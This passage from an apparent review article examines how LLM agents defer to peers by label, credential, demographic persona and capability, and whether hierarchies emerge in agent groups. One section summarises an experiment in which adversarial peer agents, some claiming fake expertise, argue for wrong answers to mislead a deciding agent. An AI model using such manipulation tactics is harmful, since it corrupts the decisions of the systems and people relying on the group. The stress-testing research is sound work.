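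The researchers suspected that this was favouritism towards the model's own group, so they also tested arbitrary groups. They told the model that it was in Group Blue and that its peers were in Group Blue or Group Green. It adopted the wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when all the peers were Blue and in 4.2% when they were all Green. Swapping the colours made almost no difference. The outsider label reduced peers' influence about three times as much as the insider label increased it. Neither colour ranks above the other, so a label can change a peer's influence without giving the peer any status.

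#### Credentials against group membership

Soffer and colleagues then used labels that do imply a ranking. They described the peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems in one version, and as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents in another. Separately, they told the model that it had the credential, told it that it didn't, or said nothing about its standing. A majority could therefore have the credential but belong to the other group, or lack it but belong to the model's own group.

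The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the two versions.

| What the prompt told the model about itself | All seven peers wrong and credentialed | Six credentialed peers wrong, one uncredentialed peer right | All seven peers wrong and uncredentialed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 35.8% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 28.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

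Averaging over the top and bottom rows separates the effects of the two factors. A credentialed majority was about 14 points more influential than an uncredentialed one, and a majority that shared the model's standing was about 7 points more influential than one that did not. Credentials had the larger effect, but the model still favoured its own group.

This favour varied across conditions, which the averages obscure. With the "aligned" wording, models followed a credentialed majority in 23.0% of trials when they shared its credential and 14.9% when they did not. With the "audited" wording, unaudited models followed an audited majority almost as often as audited models did (22.9% and 24.1%). The favour was clear with both wordings only when the majority lacked the credential.

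A safety audit has no obvious bearing on whether an agent can answer a science question. "Unaudited" means only that nobody has checked the peer, whereas "unaligned" might suggest that it is trying to mislead. The audit label still had a substantial effect. When the model's own status was not stated, audited peers persuaded the model in 20.0% of trials and unaudited peers in 8.0%. This comparison comes closer to testing rank unrelated to the task than anything in Barkett's experiment.

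#### The ally who makes things worse

The strangest result is in the middle column of the table, where one of the seven peers now gives the right answer. Fewer peers are wrong, and the model has some support for its original view. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, one such ally reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Here, an uncredentialed ally raised conformity to the credentialed majority, from 23.5% to 35.8% when the model had the credential too.

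The same thing happened with ordinary group labels. Across the colour, human-or-AI and model-family groupings, the model adopted the wrong answer of a majority from its own group in 16.7% of trials. The rate was 21.4% when a correct peer from the other group dissented, but 16.4% when the dissenter came from the model's own group. A dissenter from the model's own group did reduce conformity to a majority of outsiders, from 7.6% to 5.2%.

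Soffer and colleagues conclude that models take account of an ally's identity even when the ally is right. One possible mechanism is that a label is more useful as a cue when it separates two answers. An audit can help the model choose between peers if six audited peers choose C and an unaudited one chooses B, but not if all seven are audited. This resembles the idea in expectation states theory that an attribute becomes salient when group members differ on it. The mechanism would also explain why the ally's label matters even when the prompt doesn't state the model's own standing.

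Asking models to reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%. It also reduced their favouritism towards their own group but did not remove it, since a direct comparison showed that they still followed their own group more often than the other (8.1% versus 5.6%, p = .001). The researchers report that reasoning neutralised the group effects because neither group's majority then differed reliably from an unlabelled one. They tested credentials only without reasoning, so it is unknown whether reasoning would also shrink the 14-point credential effect.

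All 12 models come from older Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the smaller ones account for much of the effect. When peers were unlabelled, the two smallest models adopted the wrong answer in about 28% of trials, compared with about 7% for the four largest.

### Stronger and weaker partners

In none of these experiments did researchers simply tell a model that its partner was a more capable model. Soffer and colleagues did tell models which family they and their peers belonged to. Models followed peers described as members of their own family (Qwen peers for a Qwen model, for example) more than peers described as GPT models, by 16.4% to 6.9% on average across the 12 models. If these mostly small models took the GPT name as a sign of greater ability, the effect was too weak to outweigh their tendency to follow other families less.

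Batra and colleagues came closer by stating how well a peer had performed. They showed each of three small open-weight models a peer's argument for an answer that differed from its own. They described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured the odds of the peer's answer relative to the model's own.

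Giving a peer a strong record instead of a poor one multiplied these odds by 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary person multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

So models respond to information about how good a partner is at the task, and this information can cancel the advantage of a title. Differences in design may explain why the professorship had a small effect in Batra's study while experts had a large one in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, where as many as nine experts gave answers without arguments. Batra used a single professor, who gave an argument that the model could assess for itself, and the prompt always mentioned a track record next to the title, even if only to state that it was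 unknown.

#### Ability that shows only in the message

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, varied the actual capability of an agent's peers. The agent made the final decision after reading answers and short justifications from five peers. The researchers instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer and changed which model those adversaries ran on. The deciding agent saw only labels such as "agent 3", so it could infer ability only from the quality of the message.

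The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy when three of the five peers were adversaries. All agents ran on the 7-billion- or 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Task | 7B decides, 7B adversaries | 7B decides, 14B adversaries | 14B decides, 7B adversaries | 14B decides, 14B adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite social stereotypes | 75.0% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 69.4% |
| Difficult exam questions | 29.9% | 22.6% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
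| Deciding whether a tool is needed | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 8.8% |
| Choosing the right tool | 69.5% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 58.7% |

The larger adversary did more damage in every row, whichever model was deciding. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the larger model may have made better arguments for the wrong answer, which would be more convincing even to an agent that had formed no view of its peers' expertise.

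Capability does not fully explain how damaging an adversary is either. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Qwen2.5 14B, but it did less damage on three of the four tasks when the 7B model was deciding. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments more persuasive when they come from their own model family. This agrees with Soffer's result for family names, although here the deciding agent did not know its peers' families.

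They also describe a case in which one 14B adversary persuaded a 7B agent even though four peers had the right answer, and conclude that a peer's intelligence can outweigh a majority. Such cases must be uncommon, because replacing a single 7B adversary with a 14B one lowered accuracy on the stereotype questions only from 88.9% to 87.2%.

In a further test, the adversaries presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts. This made the 14B agent less accurate on the exam questions but did not further harm the 7B agent. The comparison probably understates the effect of claimed expertise, because one of the baseline adversaries' five standard prompts already permitted "fake authority" and two others asked for an authoritative justification.

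Other studies suggest that stronger partners are not always more influential. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, in one set of logic games, agents corrected themselves 80% of the time when GPT-5-mini supplied the reasoning and 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did. The researchers suggest that weak models cannot judge the quality of what they read. In Ko's study, the capable partners were also designed to be wrong every time. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) had models of unequal ability debate each other, and in most pairings agents adopted helpful messages more often than adversarial ones.

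### Why authority behind a norm made no clear difference

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found that conformity did not rise steadily with authority, which is puzzling if an expert label has such a large effect. The researcher gave most agents in a group private objections to a policy and then recorded what they said in a discussion. Conformity was highest (88%) when a few people had casually mentioned the norm, lowest (80%) when there had been an informal poll or some vocal supporters, and in between for stronger endorsements.

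A test on all 800 runs indicated that the five levels differed (p = .005), but separate tests of each model found no significant difference in six of the eight. The researcher attributes the pooled result to the large sample. Each level also used its own 20 scenarios, so the differences could instead come from the topics. Neither explanation implies that authority had an effect.

The absence of a competing source cannot explain the contrast with the expert studies, because experts had much more influence than friends in the first experiment of *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, even though all the sources agreed. The result with the uncredentialed ally suggests that a competing source may still strengthen the effect of a label.

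A ceiling effect can partly explain this result, since Kimi-K2.7 conformed 93.7% of the time on average, which left little room for authority to increase conformity. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent had to voice opposition to count as dissenting. But a ceiling effect can hardly explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, which conformed only 64.2% of the time on average.

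The task probably matters more. The expert studies asked for an answer, whereas these agents already had an opinion and had to decide how much of it to express. Unlike an expert's answer, which is evidence about what is true, a chief executive's order gives agents a reason to keep quiet about a policy's faults but no evidence that the policy is good. The subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since expert labels also changed moral judgements.

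Agents had that reason at every level. The instructions for writing the scenarios required the authority to make dissent "socially costly" even when the authority was only a few peers, and the agents' prompts included an instruction to fit in. The five levels also mix different kinds of influence: the number of supporters at the bottom, a respected figure in the middle and formal power at the top. There was no strong reason to expect conformity to rise steadily from one level to the next.

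The null result is therefore weak evidence that models ignore authority. A better test would change only who endorses the policy in each scenario and leave out the pressure to fit in. When the researcher removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that most people seemed to agree, average conformity fell to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% for GPT-4o-mini, low enough that an effect of authority could show.

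## Do gender, race and other social categories carry rank among agents?

Gender and race labels change how much influence an agent has, but the order is roughly the reverse of the one found in human groups. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) showed agents the same answers and arguments under different labels. Agents were less likely to adopt a position from a partner labelled White than from one with any other racial label, and usually less likely to adopt it from a man than from a woman. Nobody has yet tested why.

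This is the closest available test of diffuse status. Barkett's senior agent was an expert in the task, and even a safety audit suggests somebody has checked the agent. But the words "a woman" or "a Hispanic person" carry no information about skill in organic chemistry. If such a label changes an agent's influence while the agent's message stays the same, the change must come from the category.

### Trustworthiness and insistence

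Li and colleagues used two tasks. The problem-solving task had 455 graduate-level science questions. On each one, two agents started with different answers, one right and one wrong, and each then gave an updated answer. The persuasion task had 854 claims, none explicitly about gender or race, on topics such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. One agent argued against another's position on each claim.

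The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek V3. The gender personas were woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary, and the racial ones were White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. In the first experiment, only one agent had a persona. Its partner, the default agent, had none but knew the other's label. Each pair had a single exchange, which gave two measures:

trustworthiness of a persona = cases in which the default agent adopts the persona agent's position ÷ all cases

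insistence of a persona = 1 − (cases in which the persona agent adopts the default agent's position ÷ all cases)

Trustworthiness here measures how often one agent defers to the other. The two agents always start out disagreeing, so differences in how often they disagree cannot distort this rate, as they can in Barkett's experiment. The researchers also wrote the opening messages in advance, so a persona could not gain influence by arguing better.

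Li and colleagues report average differences of 5.3 percentage points for trustworthiness and 4.3 for insistence. These figures compare each persona with having no persona, so they could be this large even if all the groups were equally influential. The gap between the highest and lowest group is a better measure of inequality, and it averaged 6.7 points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence. Even this gap slightly overstates the inequality, because chance alone produces some difference. With five equally influential groups and 910 independent cases each, the expected gap would be about 3 points, and three of the six trustworthiness gaps in problem solving were smaller than that. The gaps in persuasion were larger, and Li and colleagues found them statistically significant for all three models.

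The table shows trustworthiness for four of the nine personas.

| Task and model | No persona | Woman | Man | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving, GPT-4o | 82.7% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Problem solving, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8% | 52.9% | 43.6% | 54.5% | 46.1% |
| Problem solving, DeepSeek V3 | 57.2% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 67.9% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
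| Persuasion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 34.6% |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek V3 | 75.4% | 80.4% | 76.7% | 82.1% | 72.5% |

The White persona had the lowest score of the four racial personas in every row. The male persona had the lowest score of the five gender personas in four rows, but the highest in problem solving with DeepSeek V3.

Li and colleagues compare this pattern to the public's growing distrust of elites. That comparison is doubtful for gender, because the first column of figures shows that men had more influence than agents with no persona in five of the six rows. They scored low only because women gained more. For race, the White label reduced influence in five rows, by 1.5 to 4.0 points, but in persuasion the Black label raised it by 6.7 to 9.6 points. Most of the racial gap in persuasion therefore came from extra weight given to Black agents.

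The claim that men and White people are also less insistent has weaker support. In problem solving, White agents were the least insistent racial group with Gemini and DeepSeek, but Black agents were the least insistent with GPT-4o. In persuasion with Gemini, White agents were among the most insistent and women were the least insistent gender group. A few of the published averages for insistence also do not match the figures they summarise.

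Insistence is harder to interpret than trustworthiness. The system prompt told the persona agent to mirror "the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so it may have given way because it was imitating someone it expected to know less. Li and colleagues reply that accuracy without any interaction varied little between personas, but the gap between the best and worst persona was 2.2 to 5.7 points, about as large as many of the gaps in insistence. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant demographic personas could lower an agent's performance by up to 19%. Trustworthiness doesn't have this problem, because the persona agent's message was already written and the default agent had no persona to imitate.

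### Pairs, longer conversations and larger groups

When both agents had personas, they favoured partners with the same label, as in Soffer's experiments with arbitrary groups. In persuasion, agents gave way to a same-label partner 3.3 to 12.3 points more often than to partners on average. In problem solving the difference was smaller, and for race with Gemini it reversed. In-group favour does not by itself rank one group above another, since every group benefits among its own members.

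The racial difference persisted over longer conversations. After five rounds with GPT-4o or Gemini, Black agents persuaded White agents nearly 10 points more often than White agents persuaded Black ones, and with DeepSeek the gap was 24 points. As in the study of job titles, swapping the roles changes both the speaker's and the listener's labels, so either could cause the gap. Here the first experiment helps to separate their effects. With Gemini, the Black persona scored 12.9 points higher than the White one on trustworthiness in persuasion, while their insistence scores differed by less than 2 points. The speaker's label therefore probably accounts for most of the gap. In the longer conversations, however, persuaders also wrote new arguments, which may have varied with their personas.

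Li and colleagues conclude that the biases persist in larger groups, but their problem-solving results contain an exception. In each group, half the agents started with the right answer and the other half shared the same wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of the groups that reached agreement.

| Model | Agents who began with the right answer | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
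| GPT-4o | White | 57.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Black | 66.7% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | White | 50.5% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black | 67.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | White | 61.1% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Black | 76.1% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, groups of every size did better when the Black agents were right than when the White agents were. With Gemini, this was true only of pairs. Its groups of four and six adopted the White agents' answers more often, by a statistically significant margin. A model evidently does not apply the same ranking to groups of every size. Still, swapping the labels changed a group's accuracy by 6 to 17 points, even though the starting answers were the same.

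### Ranking people from outside

A model can also rank people without interacting with them. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 45,000 combinations of first and last names and asked it to predict each student's mathematics scores, hourly wage and chance of becoming a chief executive from the name alone.

| Names | Predicted school maths score, boys | Girls, compared with boys | Predicted hourly wage, boys | Girls, compared with boys |
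|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | +0.9 | $20.40 | −$0.30 |
| Indian | 85.6 | +1.4 | $20.10 | −$0.50 |
| White | 84.7 | +2.0 | $20.10 | −$0.20 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | +1.9 | $18.50 | −$0.30 |
| Thai | 79.2 | +0.6 | $17.90 | −$0.10 |

In one study, GPT-4o-mini gave girls higher marks than boys but lower pay. Llama 3.2 refused most of the questions, but when it predicted competition scores, it gave White and Indian names the highest, at 95 points, and Chinese names 91. Thai names came last with both models. The study included no Black names because the researchers found many Black surnames hard to distinguish from White ones.

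The two studies can be compared directly on one pair of groups, White and Hispanic. GPT-4o-mini predicted that students with White names would do better than those with Hispanic names on every measure, but in Li's persuasion task, GPT-4o agents adopted a White partner's position 9.9 points less often than a Hispanic partner's. These results don't seem to fit expectation states theory, which predicts more influence for those expected to be more competent. The studies used different models, and a name is a different cue from an explicit label, so the comparison only tentatively suggests that the agents' deference to Hispanic partners may not have reflected higher expectations of their competence.

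In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people discuss a sea-survival exercise in groups of four and elect a leader. They then gave models the participants' profiles and discussion transcripts and had the models vote in their place. When names and pronouns were visible, the people elected men in 65% of groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 61%, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 57% and GPT-4.1 mini in 50%. None of the models favoured women. The models judged a conversation between humans and never tried to influence one another, so the results concern how models choose leaders, not how they defer to each other.

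### Typecasting on the job

Agents can also form expectations of one another from what happens while they work. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, gave identical agents numbers for names and assigned them random jobs, such as data scientist, manager or janitor. Every agent had the same 80% chance of success at every job. The agents saw the results, exchanged messages and then described which jobs suited which agents. In a second phase of some runs, another agent assigned the jobs as boss.

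Within a single run, the agents typecast one another, and some pairings of agent and job reached scores of 0.8 to 1.0. Across all runs, the pairings were nearly uniform. Nothing about "person 3" made it a natural janitor, but in a particular run the others could come to see it as one. Guo and Xu measure this with a role stereotyping index:

index = (highest category score ÷ total of all category scores) × ln(number of categories)

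It averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 when a boss assigned the jobs. The boss's choices could create a loop like the one between the professor and the student, because an agent that does well at a job gets it again and then has more successes to point to.

The evidence that interaction caused the typecasting is weaker than Guo and Xu suggest. Random assignment gives agents different work histories, especially in short runs. If an agent draws four jobs at random from four categories, on average 53% of them will fall in its most common category. Colleagues who only matched it to the work they had seen it do would produce an index of about 0.74. Longer runs would weaken this effect, and a control in which agents saw the results but exchanged no messages would measure it. The researchers' other evidence comes from using a model to check the logs for stereotypes. It flagged them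 in 98% to 100% of runs, with or without a boss, so this method could hardly detect a difference.

In a separate set of runs, Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with names, ages, genders and descriptions of appearance, and the pairings no longer evened out across runs. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 as a data scientist. Guo and Xu say the overall pattern matches common social stereotypes, but their other example, a score of 0.06 as a janitor for a 32-year-old woman named Esperanza Morales, does not match a familiar one. The profiles clearly affected which jobs agents considered suitable for one another, but the results do not show whose opinions carried more weight.

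### Why the order might be reversed

One proposed explanation is overcorrection: developers train models not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and this training may lead the models to favour those groups instead. Biases in the same direction as Li's results are also common outside conversations between agents. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring, loans and university admissions, looking for influences that the models did not cite in their reasoning. Across six models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 racial effects favoured minorities, though many of these were different tests of the same bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found biases in the same directions in hiring, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Arcuschin and colleagues name overcorrection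 as a possible cause but state that they have no direct evidence for it.

Several experiments have directly tested the effect of training, but none tested its effect on influence between agents. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a large model decided whether to admit students to a class. When the prompt contained only the question, preference training reduced the model's discrimination against Black students but did not eliminate it. The model overcorrected only when the prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate. With that instruction, it treated Black and White students equally after about 600 training steps, and discriminated against White students after further training.

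More recent work follows open models through their training. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the pretrained OLMo 7B under-represented women in most occupations, while the fully trained version over-represented them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had its successor, OLMo 3, write stories about workers of unstated gender. By the last stage of training, the odds that a worker was a woman were 3.14 times those for the pretrained model, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%. But in nearly all the occupations examined, the pretrained model already wrote about more women than US employment figures would predict, so later training strengthened an existing tendency.

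Overcorrection also doesn't explain the results for age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after this later training and found that it made them 3.6% less likely to call back older job applicants. If the training simply taught models to favour groups that face discrimination, callbacks for older applicants should have risen.

Another possibility is that models expect more of women and minorities. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such expectations in the internal activity of three small models, using a direction that distinguishes expert users from novices. The order of racial groups varied across models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, White and Black users scored above Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma-2-9B, Black and Hispanic users scored high. These results offer little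 support for a general belief that could explain the White persona's low score in all six of Li's comparisons.

The wording of the personas may matter too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptions, such as "a Hispanic woman", are more likely to trigger stereotypes than implicit cues, such as a surname. Li and colleagues used only explicit labels. People seldom introduce a colleague as "a White person", so the phrase may lead a model to treat race as the subject of the exchange. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Arcuschin's tests often changed only a name or a pronoun, and the models still favoured women and minorities.

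The leader elections come closest to a test of visible cues in a group. When Qian and colleagues replaced names and pronouns with animal aliases, the share of men among Claude's chosen leaders rose from 57% to 73%. They suggest that Claude compensates for bias when it can see gender. However, the two conditions involved different people and discussions, and the share rose by only 9 points for GPT-4.1 mini and fell slightly for Gemini.

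No study has tested whether training or wording causes the reversal between agents. Li's first experiment would be easy to adapt, since its messages are already fixed. Running it on OLMo 3 at each stage of training, once with explicit labels and once with names, would test both explanations together.

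## Do rankings form when nobody assigns them?

Groups of language models become unequal without anyone giving them ranks, but no experiment appears to have shown that they settle into a lasting order of influence. Most studies that report a spontaneous hierarchy measured who did the most work or drew the most attention. Several also gave the agents clans, a speaking order or a visible ranking at the start. Barkett assigned the ranks by prompt and leaves open how status develops over repeated interactions.

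### What would count as an unprompted order

A convincing case that rankings form on their own would start with agents that have no assigned ranks and have equal roles, information and positions. Some agents would then have to influence the others more than the others influence them. The order would have to last from one task to the next and be consistent across pairs, so that if A usually prevails over B and B over C, A also prevails over C. The inequality would also have to exceed what chance produces among identical agents.

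Suppose four agents are writing a travel guide. If one of them always draws the maps, the group has a division of labour. If another gets most of the messages because it keeps the list of hotels, it is popular in the sense that it gets attention. If the others regularly rewrite their chapters to suit a third agent, which has no power over them and no better ideas than theirs, that agent has the kind of influence that comes with status. One agent could do all three, but each can also occur alone, and a count of messages measures only popularity.

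In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside, and gave them no task. In one run, Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for the others. It had a distinct role, but that doesn't mean it had a higher rank, with the others paying more attention to its opinions. Hashtags such as "#collaboration" also spread from one cluster of agents to the rest. This is influence, but it would suggest a ranking only if the same agents kept starting the trends.

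#### Landau's linearity index

Biologists who study pecking orders have a measure of consistency across pairs, which H. G. Landau devised in 1951. For a group of *n* members in which one member of every pair dominates the other, it is:

*h* = 12/(*n*³ − *n*) × Σ(*V* − (*n* − 1)/2)²

*V* is the number of others that a member dominates, and (*n* − 1)/2 is the average of *V* across members. The sum grows as the values of *V* spread out, and the fraction in front scales the result so that a perfectly linear order gives 1. Among language models, "A dominates B" could mean that when the two disagree, B switches to A's answer more often than A switches to B's.

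With four agents, the fraction is 12/60, or 0.2, and the average score is 1.5. If the agents dominate 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, the squared differences from 1.5 add up to 5, so *h* is 1. If they dominate 2, 2, 1 and 1 others, the squared differences add up to 1 and *h* is 0.2. The second group must contain a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

When a coin toss decides every pair among *n* agents, *h* averages 3/(*n* + 1). For four agents, that average is 0.6, which may look like a fairly strong hierarchy.

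| Agents | Pairs | Average *h* from coin tosses | Chance that coin tosses give a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.43 | 2% |
| 18 | 153 | 0.16 | practically zero |

A perfect order in a single group of four is therefore no evidence of a hierarchy. A perfect order would arise by chance less than 5% of the time only in groups of six or more. Testing the same group twice also helps, since coin tosses would reproduce all six results among four agents only once in 64 attempts. In real groups, some pairs never meet and others tie. Han de Vries published a version of the test in 1995 that allows for both.

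#### The Gini index

The Gini index measures how unequally a group shares something, such as replies or upvotes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has everything. Chance also raises the index, which would be about 0.39 if 2,000 upvotes fell at random on 1,000 agents. The index doesn't measure who influenced whom or whether the same agents stay on top, so a group can have a very high Gini index and no rank order.

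Agents may also appear to influence one another when they are only reacting to the same prompt or event. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* proposes a statistical test that distinguishes real coordination from coincidental links between agents' behavior over time.

### Pecking orders in a game of Chicken

Software agents without language have met most of these conditions. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In each episode, the program randomly paired the agents for a round of Chicken, a game in which each player chooses "hawk" or "dove" and does best by playing hawk against a dove. Each agent could see only who its opponent was. The researchers called one agent dominant over another if it was more aggressive by more than a set margin.

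All 300 populations developed a dominance hierarchy, and most were unique to their population. Some hierarchies were linear and others contained cycles, as in groups of mice. When the researchers moved trained agents into a group of untrained ones, the untrained agents learned the trained agents' existing hierarchy.

The rules of the game explain part of this result. Chicken has two stable outcomes, each with one hawk and one dove, so any pair that reaches a stable outcome will be unequal. But the rules don't require the results of different pairs to form a single ranking, or determine which agent will be at the top. These agents formed a dominance order, in which an agent yields because a clash would reduce its reward, not because it respects its opponent's competence. They also changed their own parameters over many games, whereas language-model agents usually have fixed parameters and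 carry over only what is in their conversation history or stored notes.

### Authority in a simulated village

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed claim of this kind about language models. They simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, the agents formed communities based on mutual trust, made speeches, and proposed how they and up to three others should divide their labour among three goods. Each agent then chose its own work. Each community pooled its goods and shared them out, and the agents updated their opinions of one another.

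The researchers measured an agent's "decision authority" by how closely other agents' final choices matched its proposals to them. Authority remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, with regression coefficients of 0.82 when all agents had the same skills and 0.78 when skills differed. An agent's accumulated wealth and the complexity of its speeches had no reliable independent effect.

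The link between proposals and authority is partly true by definition, because an agent that makes no proposals to others has zero authority. An agent can also gain authority without influencing anyone. If it proposes that a skilled farmer should farm, and the farmer does so, its authority rises even if the farmer would have farmed anyway. To measure influence, the researchers would need to know what each agent intended to do before hearing the proposals.

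It is also unclear whether the same agents kept their authority. Ji and colleagues show that authority stayed unequally distributed over time, but this would also be true if a different agent led in every round. Comparing each agent's authority in early and late rounds would answer this question.

The environment had no chief, but it supplied much of the social structure. Agents were told which clan they belonged to. Their prompts instructed them to rate how much respect each action showed and how strongly it asserted power, and to keep a trust score from 1 to 5 for every other agent. When the researchers removed the modules for emotion, ethics and identity, average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.382 to 0.234 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They conclude that the social order depends on this architecture and is not a general tendency of language models. The study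 is therefore weak evidence that models form rankings on their own. The drop in average authority means that agents followed proposals less closely, but it does not show that authority became more equal.

The published figures for GPT-4o-mini in this comparison match those for DeepSeek-V3 on four measures, some to three decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

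Ji and colleagues also report that authority went to agents whose clan membership coincided with social recognition. In the village where everyone had the same skills, the coefficient for this combination was 0.603 and highly significant, but it was 0.070 and not significant in another analysis of DeepSeek-V3 with equal skills. The study also measures "recognition" as the average trust an agent places in its neighbours, whereas status would depend on the trust they place in the agent.

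### Hierarchy in self-organising teams

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports "spontaneous hierarchy formation" in an experiment with more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Hierarchy depth here is the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. It grew from 1.0 with four agents to 2.0 with 64. In groups of 32 and 64 agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, depth averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on tasks with conflicting interests, but only 1.06 on tasks that combined two fields.

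Dochkina describes a depth of 2.0 as at most two layers of management. But a chain of dependence may only reflect the order in which the work has to happen. An editor has to wait for a translator's draft, for example, but isn't the translator's subordinate. To find a rank order, Dochkina would have to measure whose judgement prevailed when agents disagreed.

The communication rules also limited who could influence whom. In the arrangement that performed best, agents worked in a fixed order and each saw the finished work of everyone before it, so within a task, agents could influence only those that came after them. A researcher who treated this one-way influence as dominance would get an *h* of 1 for every group, whatever the agents wrote. In another arrangement, one agent assigned roles to all the others. Dochkina also tested arrangements in which all agents acted at the same time, which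 would be better for studying whether rankings form unprompted.

The agents' roles did not last. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and role stability fell to zero. In separate experiments, agents built skill profiles and received subtasks that suited them. The division of labour was stronger with 64 agents than with four, with role stability rising from 0.750 to 0.906, but the depth of the hierarchy stayed at 1.0.

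Dochkina also removed agents from groups of 32 whose members could all communicate with each other. The quality of the work recovered within one round, whether the removed agent was a hub or a random member. The groups evidently did not depend on any one agent for long, but an agent that is easy to replace can still have been influential.

#### A few agents do much of the work

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that all had the same model, prompt and tools. They recorded each claim an agent made and every later step that revised it, contradicted it, combined it with others or delegated work from it. In the largest groups, the most active 10% of agents accounted for up to about 34% of the effort, compared with the 10% they would have contributed if effort were split equally.

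Venkatesh and Cui compare this figure with perfect equality, but chance alone would make some agents contribute more than others. If agents averaged five contributions each, distributed at random, the most active 10% would make about 18% of them. The actual concentration is probably greater than chance would produce, but the excess is smaller than 24 points.

The proposed explanation is preferential attachment, in which things that already have attention attract more of it. Claims that had already drawn responses were more likely to draw further ones, and this effect was stronger in larger groups. Agents whose claims drew many responses early stayed involved in the discussion that followed.

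The researchers imposed the communication network, and some layouts, such as a star with one agent at the centre, favoured certain agents from the start. But reinforcement was also strong in fully connected groups, where no agent has a better position than any other, so the layout cannot be the whole explanation. This is good evidence that identical agents come to contribute unequally, but not that they defer to one another. The "elite" consists of the agents that did the most, and other agents may have returned to their claims because of the content. Attributing the same claims to different agents would show whether authorship matters.

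### Leaders on a shared canvas

The agents in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) had no goal. Each one controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square on a shared canvas and could see the whole picture. The sessions had between 9 and 25 agents and lasted about an hour. Auber describes four phases, each with different constraints on how the agents worked.

With no constraints, the agents drew elaborate pictures of their own, which never formed a coherent collective picture. In the second phase, an agent that could not describe the collective picture within a word limit had to copy a neighbour. Some agents were copied more than others, and this difference persisted over several cycles.

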